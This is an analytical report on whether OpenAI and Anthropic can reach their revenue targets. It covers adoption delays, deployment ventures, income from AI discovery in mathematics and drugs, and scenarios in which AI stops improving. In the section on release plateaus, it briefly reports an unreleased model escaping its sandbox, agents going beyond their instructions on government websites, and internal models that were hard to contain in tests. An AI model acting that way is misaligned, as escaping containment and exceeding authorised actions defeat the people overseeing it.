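| Redesign cost | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Wait before savings start | 18 months | 2 months |
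| Months of savings that cover the cost | 24 | 2.4 |
| Break-even if the project starts in January 2027 | Mid-2030 | May 2027 |
| Customer's position after two years | Down $1.5 million | Up $1.6 million |

The weaker system would go into service in mid-2028, so Anthropic would collect fees for only half of its target year. The stronger system also suits far more customers. Suppose a firm wants to recover its costs within a year of going live and expects to save $1,000 per employee. If the redesign costs the same regardless of firm size, the firm needs 2,000 employees to justify the weaker system and 200 to justify the stronger one. According to Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees are under 1% of American firms but employ 56% of workers.

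The assumption of equal savings favors the stronger system. Electric motors saved little until owners rebuilt their factories, and an AI agent added to an unchanged office might similarly save less than it would if the office reorganized around it. A lab with a 2028 revenue target would presumably accept smaller savings for its customers in exchange for faster adoption.

Today's agents have only part of this surplus. Claude Code's estimated run rate roughly quadrupled between February and the end of April, much too fast for customers to have reorganized around it. But engineers already had the files, tests and ways to undo changes that an agent needs. In June's tests on long office tasks, agents often guessed instead of asking, a habit that a good new hire would soon drop.

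### The "normal technology" objection

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the pace of adoption depends on how quickly organizations can change, not on AI's ability. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from diffusion, when people and institutions change how they work. They argue that diffusion takes decades for technologies this general, as it did for electricity.

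In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a hospital study. Such failures only show up in real use, so careful institutions expand slowly, and a more capable model still has to build a track record with patients. Hospitals were also slow to adopt electronic health records, even with tens of billions of dollars in federal incentives. The share of American hospitals with a basic system rose from 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015.

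The arithmetic that limits productivity gains also limits how much AI can shorten delays. If a 14-month project consists of five months of approvals and nine months of preparation, an agent that eliminates 90% of the preparation still leaves a wait of about six months, and one that eliminates all of it leaves five.

Regulated industries aren't behind in the adoption data. American health care businesses used AI slightly more than the average business this autumn, and finance was among the leading sectors at the end of 2025. Much of that use is probably for paperwork rather than diagnoses or lending decisions, but labs can earn revenue from that too. New firms can also design themselves around AI from the start, as new factories did around electric motors, though they would need years to win much business from established ones.

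The revenue targets also require far less change than the transformation Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. The labs' business revenue would be roughly 1% of the value of knowledge work, and it could come largely from coding, documents and research, where most errors can be undone. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies more strongly to insurance claims, payments and medical decisions. I think they are probably right about that work through 2028, and a longer delay would hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic.

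### Engineers on loan

Both labs are now trying to shorten the delay by placing software engineers inside customers' organizations to build the labs' products into the customers' systems. This role, called forward-deployed engineer, began at the data company Palantir. Job postings for it rose by more than 800% in nine months of 2025, according to *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026).

In May, OpenAI launched a separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, to help customers put its models to use. It started with more than $4 billion from investors and about 150 engineers from Tomoro, a consultancy it agreed to buy. According to OpenAI (2026), a typical project starts by identifying where AI would help the customer most. The customer's managers then choose a few procedures, and the engineers connect the models to its data and controls and test the result. The venture bought a second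 firm, Northslope, in July (Dina, 2026). IBM's consultants will also deploy OpenAI's products (Greiner, 2026).

In July, Anthropic and the investment firm Blackstone launched Ode, a $1.5 billion venture of the same kind (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*). Anthropic is also planning a European consultancy with the private equity firm Hg, with offices in London and Berlin, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*). Private equity investors are useful partners because they own many mid-sized companies that lack the staff to deploy AI themselves, according to Axios (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity*).

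Few results have been published. The best example is a credit-risk tool that staff at the Spanish bank BBVA had worked on for months. According to 赵, its accuracy rose from under 60% to 80% after an OpenAI engineer suggested adding agents that check other agents' output. The gain came from knowing how to use the technology, which supports the labs' case for sending engineers. But BBVA is a founding partner of the venture, so it isn't a neutral source, and 80% is too low for a bank to stop checking the tool's output.

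Engineers lent to customers can't reach enough of them to meet the targets. 赵 reports that the OpenAI venture has hundreds of engineers and places one to five with each customer. If 500 engineers work in teams of three for nine months at a time, they can serve about 220 customers a year. The venture's partners back more than 2,000 businesses, so serving all of them would take about nine years. To bring in $10 billion, a tenth of the minimum OpenAI needs from non-coding business work in 2030, each of the 220 customers served in a year would have to spend $45 million. In November, the ventures were still working out how to charge and where to find enough engineers, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*.

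The labs could reach many more customers if agents took over most of the engineers' work, such as reading a customer's files and mapping its procedures. A drop in engineer-months per customer would be good evidence that better AI is shortening the delay, but neither company publishes that number.

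## Can scientific discovery by AI bring in revenue before 2030?

Scientific discovery will probably earn OpenAI and Anthropic very little before 2030, beyond what researchers pay to use their tools. AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics this year, but nobody pays to use a theorem. A new drug can earn billions of dollars, but one that a company starts developing today would probably not reach patients before the mid-2030s. The milestone for paid discovery is $3.5 billion a year from licenses, royalties or research contracts, and neither lab has published a figure for such income.

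### What the labs have proposed

OpenAI's first idea was to charge a monthly fee for AI research agents. In March 2025, it told investors about three tiers of agent, costing $2,000 a month for office professionals, $10,000 for software developers and $20,000 for PhD-level research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch AI agents with monthly fees up to $20,000*. It expected the three tiers together to supply 20% to 25% of its revenue. About 14,600 research agents at $20,000 a month would bring in $3.5 billion a year. But $20,000 now buys 500 million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra at list price, so few customers would pay that much each month for a single agent.

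In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief named licensing, intellectual property agreements, and outcome-based pricing as future sources of income (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). She also suggested on the company's podcast that OpenAI could receive part of the sales of drugs its AI helped to develop, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*. Kevin Weil of OpenAI then had to reassure users that the company wasn't doing this yet, and that any such deal would be with a company and wouldn't affect individuals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*.

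In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might cover a drug company's AI costs and "get some royalty" in return, though it had no such partnerships, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). The next day, Albergotti (2026) predicted in *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work* that the idea would fail. One difficulty is that a company confident in its drug would rather pay for the tokens than give up a royalty, so the offer would mostly attract firms that are short of cash or doubt their own projects. When OpenAI signed a deal with Novo Nordisk in April, neither company would say whether it included a share of sales.

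Anthropic has gone further into biology. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes its prospectus on a "molecular machine" Claude discovered that might become a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing". Anthropic also writes in the prospectus that AI could cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* presents these hopes as part of the company's plan for growth after its share sale.

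No published revenue target gives a separate amount for discovery. A Chinese summary of the OpenAI presentation that the Financial Times obtained gives total revenue without splitting it by source, and press reports of Anthropic's 2028 target don't break it down either. Either company may be counting on some income from discovery, but an investor can't tell how much.

### The mathematics of 2026

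On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but says that Claude was far ahead by the end.

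OpenAI had solved another Millennium Prize problem in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite. About 10,000 agents proved in 88 hours that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof, also written largely with AI, that blow-up can happen without an outside force.

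In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central problems, one of which is about how little space is needed to turn a needle around in any number of dimensions. OpenAI published it in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. AI can evidently find new ideas, at least where a computer can check each attempt.

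### Why a proof earns almost nothing

Anyone can use a published theorem for free. American patent law excludes mathematical formulas and other abstract ideas, and copyright protects the wording of a proof but not the result. The main direct payment for a proof is a prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each Millennium problem, and its rules require a wait of at least two years after publication before an award. Two prizes would equal about what Anthropic took in every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

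The $1 million prize for the Navier–Stokes problem might not cover the cost of computing. OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked on it for up to 880,000 agent-hours in total. At that upper limit, the run cost more than $1 million if each agent used over $1.14 of computing an hour.

A famous proof could still attract customers by showing what a model can do, but there's little sign of that so far. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result in early September and its local smoothing result in late October, yet its run rate was no higher at the end of November than at the end of September. Buyers of office and coding agents apparently cared more about how GPT-6.2 handled their own work. Anthropic's proof is too recent to judge its effect on sales.

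A company can profit from mathematical discoveries by using them itself. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovered about 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centers. The same saving on the $856 billion that OpenAI plans to spend on computing and infrastructure by 2030 would be worth about $6 billion, though it would lower OpenAI's costs rather than add to its revenue.

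### From a drug target to a royalty

Drug discovery starts with a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease. Researchers then look for a molecule that acts on the target and adjust it until it is stable, safe enough to test and possible to manufacture. After laboratory and animal studies, Phase 1 trials check safety in a small group of people, Phase 2 trials look for the right dose and signs of benefit, and Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in many more patients. Royalties are a percentage of sales, so they begin only after regulators have reviewed the results and approved the drug.

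Drug development in the United States often takes 12 to 15 years, according to Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026). The most optimistic estimate from inside the industry comes from Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He thinks AI could cut the time from 12 years to seven or eight and raise the share of drugs that succeed from 8% to 16%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. He sits on Anthropic's board, so he isn't neutral.

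Narasimhan's estimate seems to assume that AI removes nearly all the time not spent on experiments. MedCity News reports his view that biological experiments take up about 60% of the timeline. That is 7.2 of the 12 years, almost exactly how long he expects the process to take with AI. Even on that schedule, a drug begun in January 2027 would arrive in 2034 or 2035.

Clinical trials are the hardest part of drug development to shorten because patients need time to get better or worse. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, has said that AI can't shorten them, according to Dataconomy. AI could still help by identifying drugs that are less likely to fail.

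AI has made progress on the early steps. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed proteins meant to attach to 15 targets and succeeded on 14. Between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. A specialist has historically needed weeks or months per target, so the time saved is small compared with 12 years. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, who leads the AI drug company Xaira, says in SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* that the next step is turning successful designs into stable, manufacturable drugs. He doesn't expect to do that at the push of a button anytime soon.

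Rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring from Insilico Medicine, is the drug closest to showing what AI can earn. Insilico used AI to find both the target and the molecule. It dosed the first Phase 3 patient on September 9, 2026, and its lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026). On that estimate, approval would come between September 2029 and September 2030, about nine years after Insilico announced the molecule in early 2021.

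Rentosertib could therefore be on sale for three to fifteen months before the end of 2030, and new drugs usually sell slowly at first. Any revenue would go to Insilico, which developed the drug with its own AI. Insilico's program has a five-year head start and could only just earn something by 2030, so a royalty that OpenAI or Anthropic negotiates next year would almost certainly earn nothing by then.

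### More ideas than laboratories can test

The same delay shows up in ordinary research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and almost half used it every day. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

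Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten good experiments a month and has the staff and equipment to run ten. If AI raises the number of ideas to 15, five go untested every month, and the laboratory produces no more results than before. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up earlier stages, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

A laboratory in this position gains more from better ideas than from more ideas. If AI could pick experiments that succeed 16% of the time instead of 8%, the same ten experiments a month would produce twice as many successes. Until AI can do this, the laboratory has little reason to buy more tokens for generating hypotheses. This may be one reason Anthropic is building its own facilities. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that the company's biology work now goes beyond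 computer evaluations.

Saving seven hours a week is still worth about $24,000 a year per scientist, at $75 an hour over 46 working weeks. That is 27 times the $900 that Anthropic earns from the average Claude Enterprise user outside coding. The true saving may be smaller, since developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Four ways to charge

| Way to charge | When the money arrives | What would bring in $3.5 billion a year |
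|---|---|---|
| Sell tools to researchers | Immediately | 3.9 million researchers paying $900 each |
| Charge for each result | Within months, once an experiment confirms it | 3,500 results at $1 million each |
| Take a royalty on a customer's sales | After approval | 5% of $70 billion in drug sales |
| Own the discovery | After approval, and after paying for the trials | Four drugs selling about $900 million each |

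Both labs now mostly sell tools. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an app that searches scientific databases, runs analyses and records how it produced each figure. The app is included in existing subscriptions, so a biologist who already pays for Claude brings in no extra money unless she moves to a bigger plan. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, in April, and the drug companies Moderna and Amgen are adopting it, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI debuts AI model GPT-Rosalind to speed up drug discovery*.

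Anthropic works with nine of the ten biggest drug companies, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026). One of its deals gives Claude to more than 30,000 Bristol Myers Squibb employees, Pharmaceutical Technology reports. Sales like these count as revenue from office work, not discovery. At $900 per employee, the Bristol Myers Squibb deal would be worth $27 million a year, which is useful but tiny beside a target of $190 billion.

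Charging per result is the only way to earn discovery income quickly. A customer could pay once its own experiment confirms that a protein attaches to its target, rather than waiting for a drug. But a specialist who spends a month on that task costs about $12,000 at $75 an hour, which limits the price. At $12,000 each, a lab would need to sell about 290,000 results a year to reach $3.5 billion, while human DNA contains only about 20,000 protein-coding genes. A lab could charge far more for a molecule ready for human trials, but AI can't yet deliver one reliably.

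At a generous royalty of 5%, a lab would need 70 drugs that each sell $1 billion a year to earn $3.5 billion a year. American regulators approve about 50 new drugs in a typical year, and most of them never sell that much. The lab would need a stake in about 875 candidates if 8% succeed, or about 440 if 16% do. It could sell its future royalties to investors to get the money earlier, but they would pay little for drugs that haven't reached late trials.

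An AI lab that owns a drug gets the largest share of any profit but also bears the largest costs. Anthropic has started down this route with programs for neglected diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. R&D World reports that Anthropic wants to gain experience in drug development, which suggests that it doesn't expect much direct income from these programs. Choosing neglected diseases also avoids competing with the drug companies that buy Claude, which might hesitate to share their data with a supplier that could become a rival. In April, Anthropic also paid roughly $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a startup with eight employees.

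The biggest deals so far have gone to companies that already have molecules. Eli Lilly agreed to pay Insilico up to $2.75 billion for new drugs, according to BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch*, though most of the money in such contracts usually depends on the drugs passing trials and reaching the market. Insilico has also taken a drug as far as Phase 3, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has done.

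Research budgets are large enough for the $3.5 billion milestone. Companies and governments worldwide spend about $3 trillion a year on research and development. The drug industry spends roughly $300 billion of that, and 1.2% of its share would be enough to reach the milestone. A lab that missed the milestone entirely could make up the difference with slightly more revenue from office or coding work.

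Other fields might bring in revenue sooner than medicine. Friar also mentions energy systems and financial modeling. A trading firm could learn within weeks whether a new strategy works, and might agree to share the profits. But it would want to keep the strategy to itself, so the lab couldn't sell it to other firms.

### Who can own what an AI discovers

The law gives an AI lab no automatic share of a discovery made with its models. A US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor, and Britain's Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023. A scientist who uses AI can still get a patent if she conceived the invention herself. Her employer usually owns the patent, and the lab has no claim to it merely for supplying the AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have also generally let business customers keep the rights to what the models produce. A lab therefore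 needs a contract to collect royalties, and customers can refuse to sign one.

Under this rule, the more of the work Claude does alone, the harder it is for anyone at Anthropic to claim to have conceived the result. If nobody qualifies as the inventor, rivals could copy the discovery as soon as Anthropic published it. A new chemical drug would have some protection even without a patent, because American regulators generally won't approve a generic copy for at least five years, but a gene-editing tool for laboratories would have none.

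Even a valuable patent may earn modest sums. Scientists showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and the first treatment based on it won approval in late 2023. Vertex, which makes the treatment, then licensed key patents from Editas for $50 million upfront, a possible further $50 million, and $10 million to $40 million a year. If Anthropic's molecular machine proved as important as CRISPR and followed the same schedule, the first treatment based on it would arrive around 2037.

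## What would revenue look like if AI stopped improving after 2026?

If the AI on sale in December 2026 never got materially better, Anthropic's revenue would probably be between $82 billion and $135 billion in 2028, compared with its target of $190 billion to $200 billion. OpenAI's would probably be between $53 billion and $237 billion in 2030, compared with its target of $350 billion. AI research shows few signs of stalling, but a plateau in the AI that customers can buy could also happen for other reasons.

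### Three kinds of plateau

In a research plateau, labs can't build better models even if they spend more. In a release plateau, labs build better models but don't sell them, because they think the models are unsafe or because they have agreed on a limit. In a value plateau, new models score higher on tests, but customers won't pay more for them.

Each kind of plateau affects sales differently. A research plateau gives every rival time to catch up with the leader. During a release plateau, a lab can still use its best models internally, for example to make the models it sells cheaper to run. A value plateau may hit only one lab while its competitors keep growing.

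### Is research stalling?

OpenAI's own measurements suggest that progress is speeding up. Labs train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which includes the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining alone.

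The measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began producing important mathematical results about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the average (geometric mean) probability the models gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

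*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) covers 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. A lab at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months at the new pace and in almost three years at the old one.

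The new pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and that it applied two years of research and a backlog of unused computing within a few months. Anthropic's speed-up may have a similar explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. On this view, each lab sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, and the speed-ups don't compound.

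The measurement is also uncertain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small sample. Two broader indexes of ability don't show the same break, and METR has suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

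Even a return to the old pace wouldn't be a research plateau. Pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the length of tasks that models could complete grew from minutes to hours. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss. o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Progress would stop only if research stalled in both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

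Some forecasters expect AI to keep improving quickly after 2026. On November 10, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

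Their biggest reason for the update was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of this had been less than 4%. The update shows how uncertain such forecasts are. In February, two of the same forecasters calculated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). The new forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially.

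### Why progress could slow later

Computing can't keep growing at its recent rate. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 post, argues that reinforcement learning produced a burst of progress because labs could quickly raise its share of computing from a low level. Once it uses about as much computing as pretraining, labs can only expand it as fast as they build data centers. The post predicted that training computing would keep growing at the same pace until 2026, when the first one-gigawatt sites for a single company would be ready. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing and research staff to slow, not counting any help from AI.

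Better data may become harder to find. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public data and public methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If labs run out of ways to improve their data, they could lose the larger source of gains. But the experiments were far smaller than frontier training runs, and labs can make new data with their models.

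A shortage of money could also slow AI progress. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for computing, and computing produces better AI. If a new model sells poorly, investors may put less into the next one, which then improves less.

These are reasons to expect slower progress toward the end of the decade, but none implies that progress will stop in January 2027. A research plateau starting then looks unlikely.

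### Better models that labs don't sell

A release plateau seems more likely, because OpenAI has already paused training twice this year over safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI tests models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported a second pause in September, after the company's agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI later reported that this pause ended on October 1, but it expects to need more pauses.

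OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). By mid-November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, so the delay lasted less than two months. Delays like these slow revenue growth but don't amount to a plateau.

The next delay could be longer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people who said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. These models have been hard to contain or control in tests, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases.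 Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may hold back even when that costs it money.

Labs might also agree on a limit. Pachocki proposed that each lab commit not to pass certain levels of loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that a limit on loss alone would therefore push labs to get more from reinforcement learning. The models on sale might then keep improving despite the limit.

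A lab could still earn money from a model it doesn't release. Mills reports that some people want to keep the strongest models inside the companies and offer products based on them for business, science and mathematics. A customer might buy a finished analysis checked by the lab's staff, without using the model directly. The lab would need many more staff to sell work this way, so it would probably earn much less than it would from open access.

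### Better models that customers don't pay more for

OpenAI may already have had a short period when a better model didn't increase its revenue. GPT-6.2 did better than GPT-6 on professional tests at lower cost, but OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. Two months is a short time, though, and Anthropic was growing quickly then, so customers hadn't lost interest in better AI in general.

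AI can also improve without getting better at the work customers do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster gains on most of its measures after reasoning models appeared, but not on WeirdML V2, a coding test with no outside tools and only five attempts. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. A bank could likewise see no faster gains in its own work if labs trained mostly on software and mathematics.

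Anthropic's third quarter is a better test, because its sales growth slowed while customers thought its models had fallen behind. Mowshowitz lists that perception among the causes of the slowdown, but sales still rose by almost half in three months.

A shortage of computing may also have held back sales. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on expensive short-term computing, which it buys when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. OpenAI also ran short of computing in September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A lab that stopped training could use the freed computing to serve more customers.

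But the third quarter wasn't a true plateau. Models released in the six months to September 30 earned more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Customers evidently switch to new models quickly, and nobody knows how much they would have spent if no new models had come out.

The same newsletter calculates that Anthropic's revenue next year would be about $82 billion if the slowdown continued, and $193 billion at the slowest of the other growth rates it measured. The $82 billion figure appears to assume that quarterly growth keeps falling by about two-thirds, to 15%, 5%, 2% and then almost nothing. Quarterly revenue would then be roughly $19.5 billion, $20.4 billion, $20.7 billion and $20.8 billion.

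One commentator offered both figures as illustrations, and Cape Fear Advisors warns that six quarters of accounts aren't enough to tell which is closer. The low figure already looks pessimistic, because Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October and its growth would have to stop almost immediately for that figure to hold.

### Wider use against falling prices

Revenue would probably keep growing for a while after AI stopped improving, because many firms barely use the AI they can already buy. You and Bye call this almost certain. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, yet only a quarter of American employers used AI by November.

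Revenue growth would slow as adoption matured. You and Bye describe revenue as a series of S-curves, in which each new ability starts a burst of sales growth that later levels off. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in the year after ChatGPT's launch and threefold the next year. Coding agents then started another burst. If AI stopped improving, sales of coding agents could keep growing until they leveled off, but no new ability would start another burst.

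Price competition, however, would hold revenue down. While the leading lab keeps improving its models, a rival that matches its last one is still behind. Once the leader stops, rivals and makers of open-weight models can catch up, and customers can choose the cheapest. Rivals can match a model quickly even while the technology is improving. About three months after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched its score on a coding index at less than half the cost, according to Latent Space.

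New models also let labs raise prices. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra used a third as many tokens for coding, so a coding job cost about 17% less. On a broader index of ability, it scored about the same as Sol and cost more to run. Without new models, labs would find it hard to justify such a price increase.

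The cost of computing limits how far prices can fall. If Anthropic cut its prices by 40% without lowering its costs, its revenue per dollar spent on computing would fall from $2.08 to $1.25, which leaves little for salaries. Prices for open-weight models also sometimes rise. In November, the Chinese developer Qwen raised one model's prices by 33% for input and 67% for output, while the price of another fell by 53%, overfeed.news reports.

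### A scenario with today's AI

This scenario assumes that the models on sale stop improving at the end of 2026. It starts from the latest run rates, $81 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI. Businesses supply an estimated $65 billion of Anthropic's total and $26 billion of OpenAI's. Anthropic's other $16 billion comes from its remaining customers, while OpenAI gets $21 billion from subscribers and $3 billion from advertising.

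| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers, per year | +20% | +30% |
| Work each business buys, per year | +40% | +60% |
| Price per task, per year | −40% | −30% |
| Business revenue, per year | 1.20 × 1.40 × 0.60 = 1.01 | 1.30 × 1.60 × 0.70 = 1.46 |
| Subscriptions and other customers, per year | No change | +20% |
| OpenAI's advertising in 2030 | $5 billion | $100 billion |

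The share of American employers using AI grew by 45% in the past year, but the firms that don't use it yet are smaller and probably less eager to. The 40% price cut is the saving Anthropic's customers got between its last two Opus models. The growth in work per customer is a guess. It is far below the recent rate because customers in that period were buying agents that kept getting better, and because people still have to review most of what today's agents produce.

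Each year's revenue is approximated by its mid-year run rate, so growth from the end of 2026 compounds for 1.5 years in the 2028 estimate and 3.5 years in the 2030 estimate. In the high version, Anthropic's business revenue in 2028 is $65 billion × 1.456^1.5, or $114 billion. Its other revenue is $16 billion × 1.2^1.5, or $21 billion. Each sum in the table lists business revenue, then subscriptions and other customers, then advertising, in billions of dollars.

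| | Low | High | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2028 | 66 + 16 = 82 | 114 + 21 = 135 | 190 to 200 |
| Anthropic, 2030 | 67 + 16 = 83 | 242 + 30 = 272 | None published |
| OpenAI, 2028 | 26 + 21 + 4 = 51 | 46 + 28 + 13 = 87 | None published |
| OpenAI, 2030 | 27 + 21 + 5 = 53 | 97 + 40 + 100 = 237 | 350 |

In the low version, use would grow a lot, but price cuts would keep the labs' revenue about the same.

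The high version is probably too generous for 2030 because it keeps the same growth rates for three and a half years, and adoption normally slows. If business revenue grew by only 20% a year after mid-2028, Anthropic would earn about $195 billion in 2030 and OpenAI about $206 billion. The starting point may be too low for Anthropic, whose run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone. If that run rate were $95 billion at the end of 2026, the high version would give Anthropic $158 billion in revenue in 2028.

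### Which targets would survive?

The first target missed would be OpenAI's $105 billion for 2027, because the scenario gives only $50 billion to $59 billion that year. OpenAI would also miss its $350 billion target for 2030, even if advertising brought in $100 billion. Goldman Sachs's forecast of $685 billion for Anthropic in 2030 is more than twice the scenario's high version.

Anthropic would probably miss its 2028 target, but it could still reach it if prices held up. With the high version's growth in customers and use, Anthropic would reach $195 billion if prices fell by no more than about 7% a year. But customers might buy less work at those prices, and rivals would have little reason to keep their own prices high. If prices fell by 30% a year, each business customer would have to more than double the amount of work it buys every year for Anthropic to reach the target.

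A shared limit on new models wouldn't necessarily protect prices. It would stop a rival from suddenly pulling ahead, but it would also leave several labs selling similar products, and developers of open-weight models might not agree to it.

The effect of a plateau also depends on when it begins. If combined revenue passed $300 billion a year and AI then stopped improving in August 2027, You and Bye think AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. A plateau that began in 2028 would probably come too late to affect Anthropic's target much, but OpenAI would have two more years of growth at risk.

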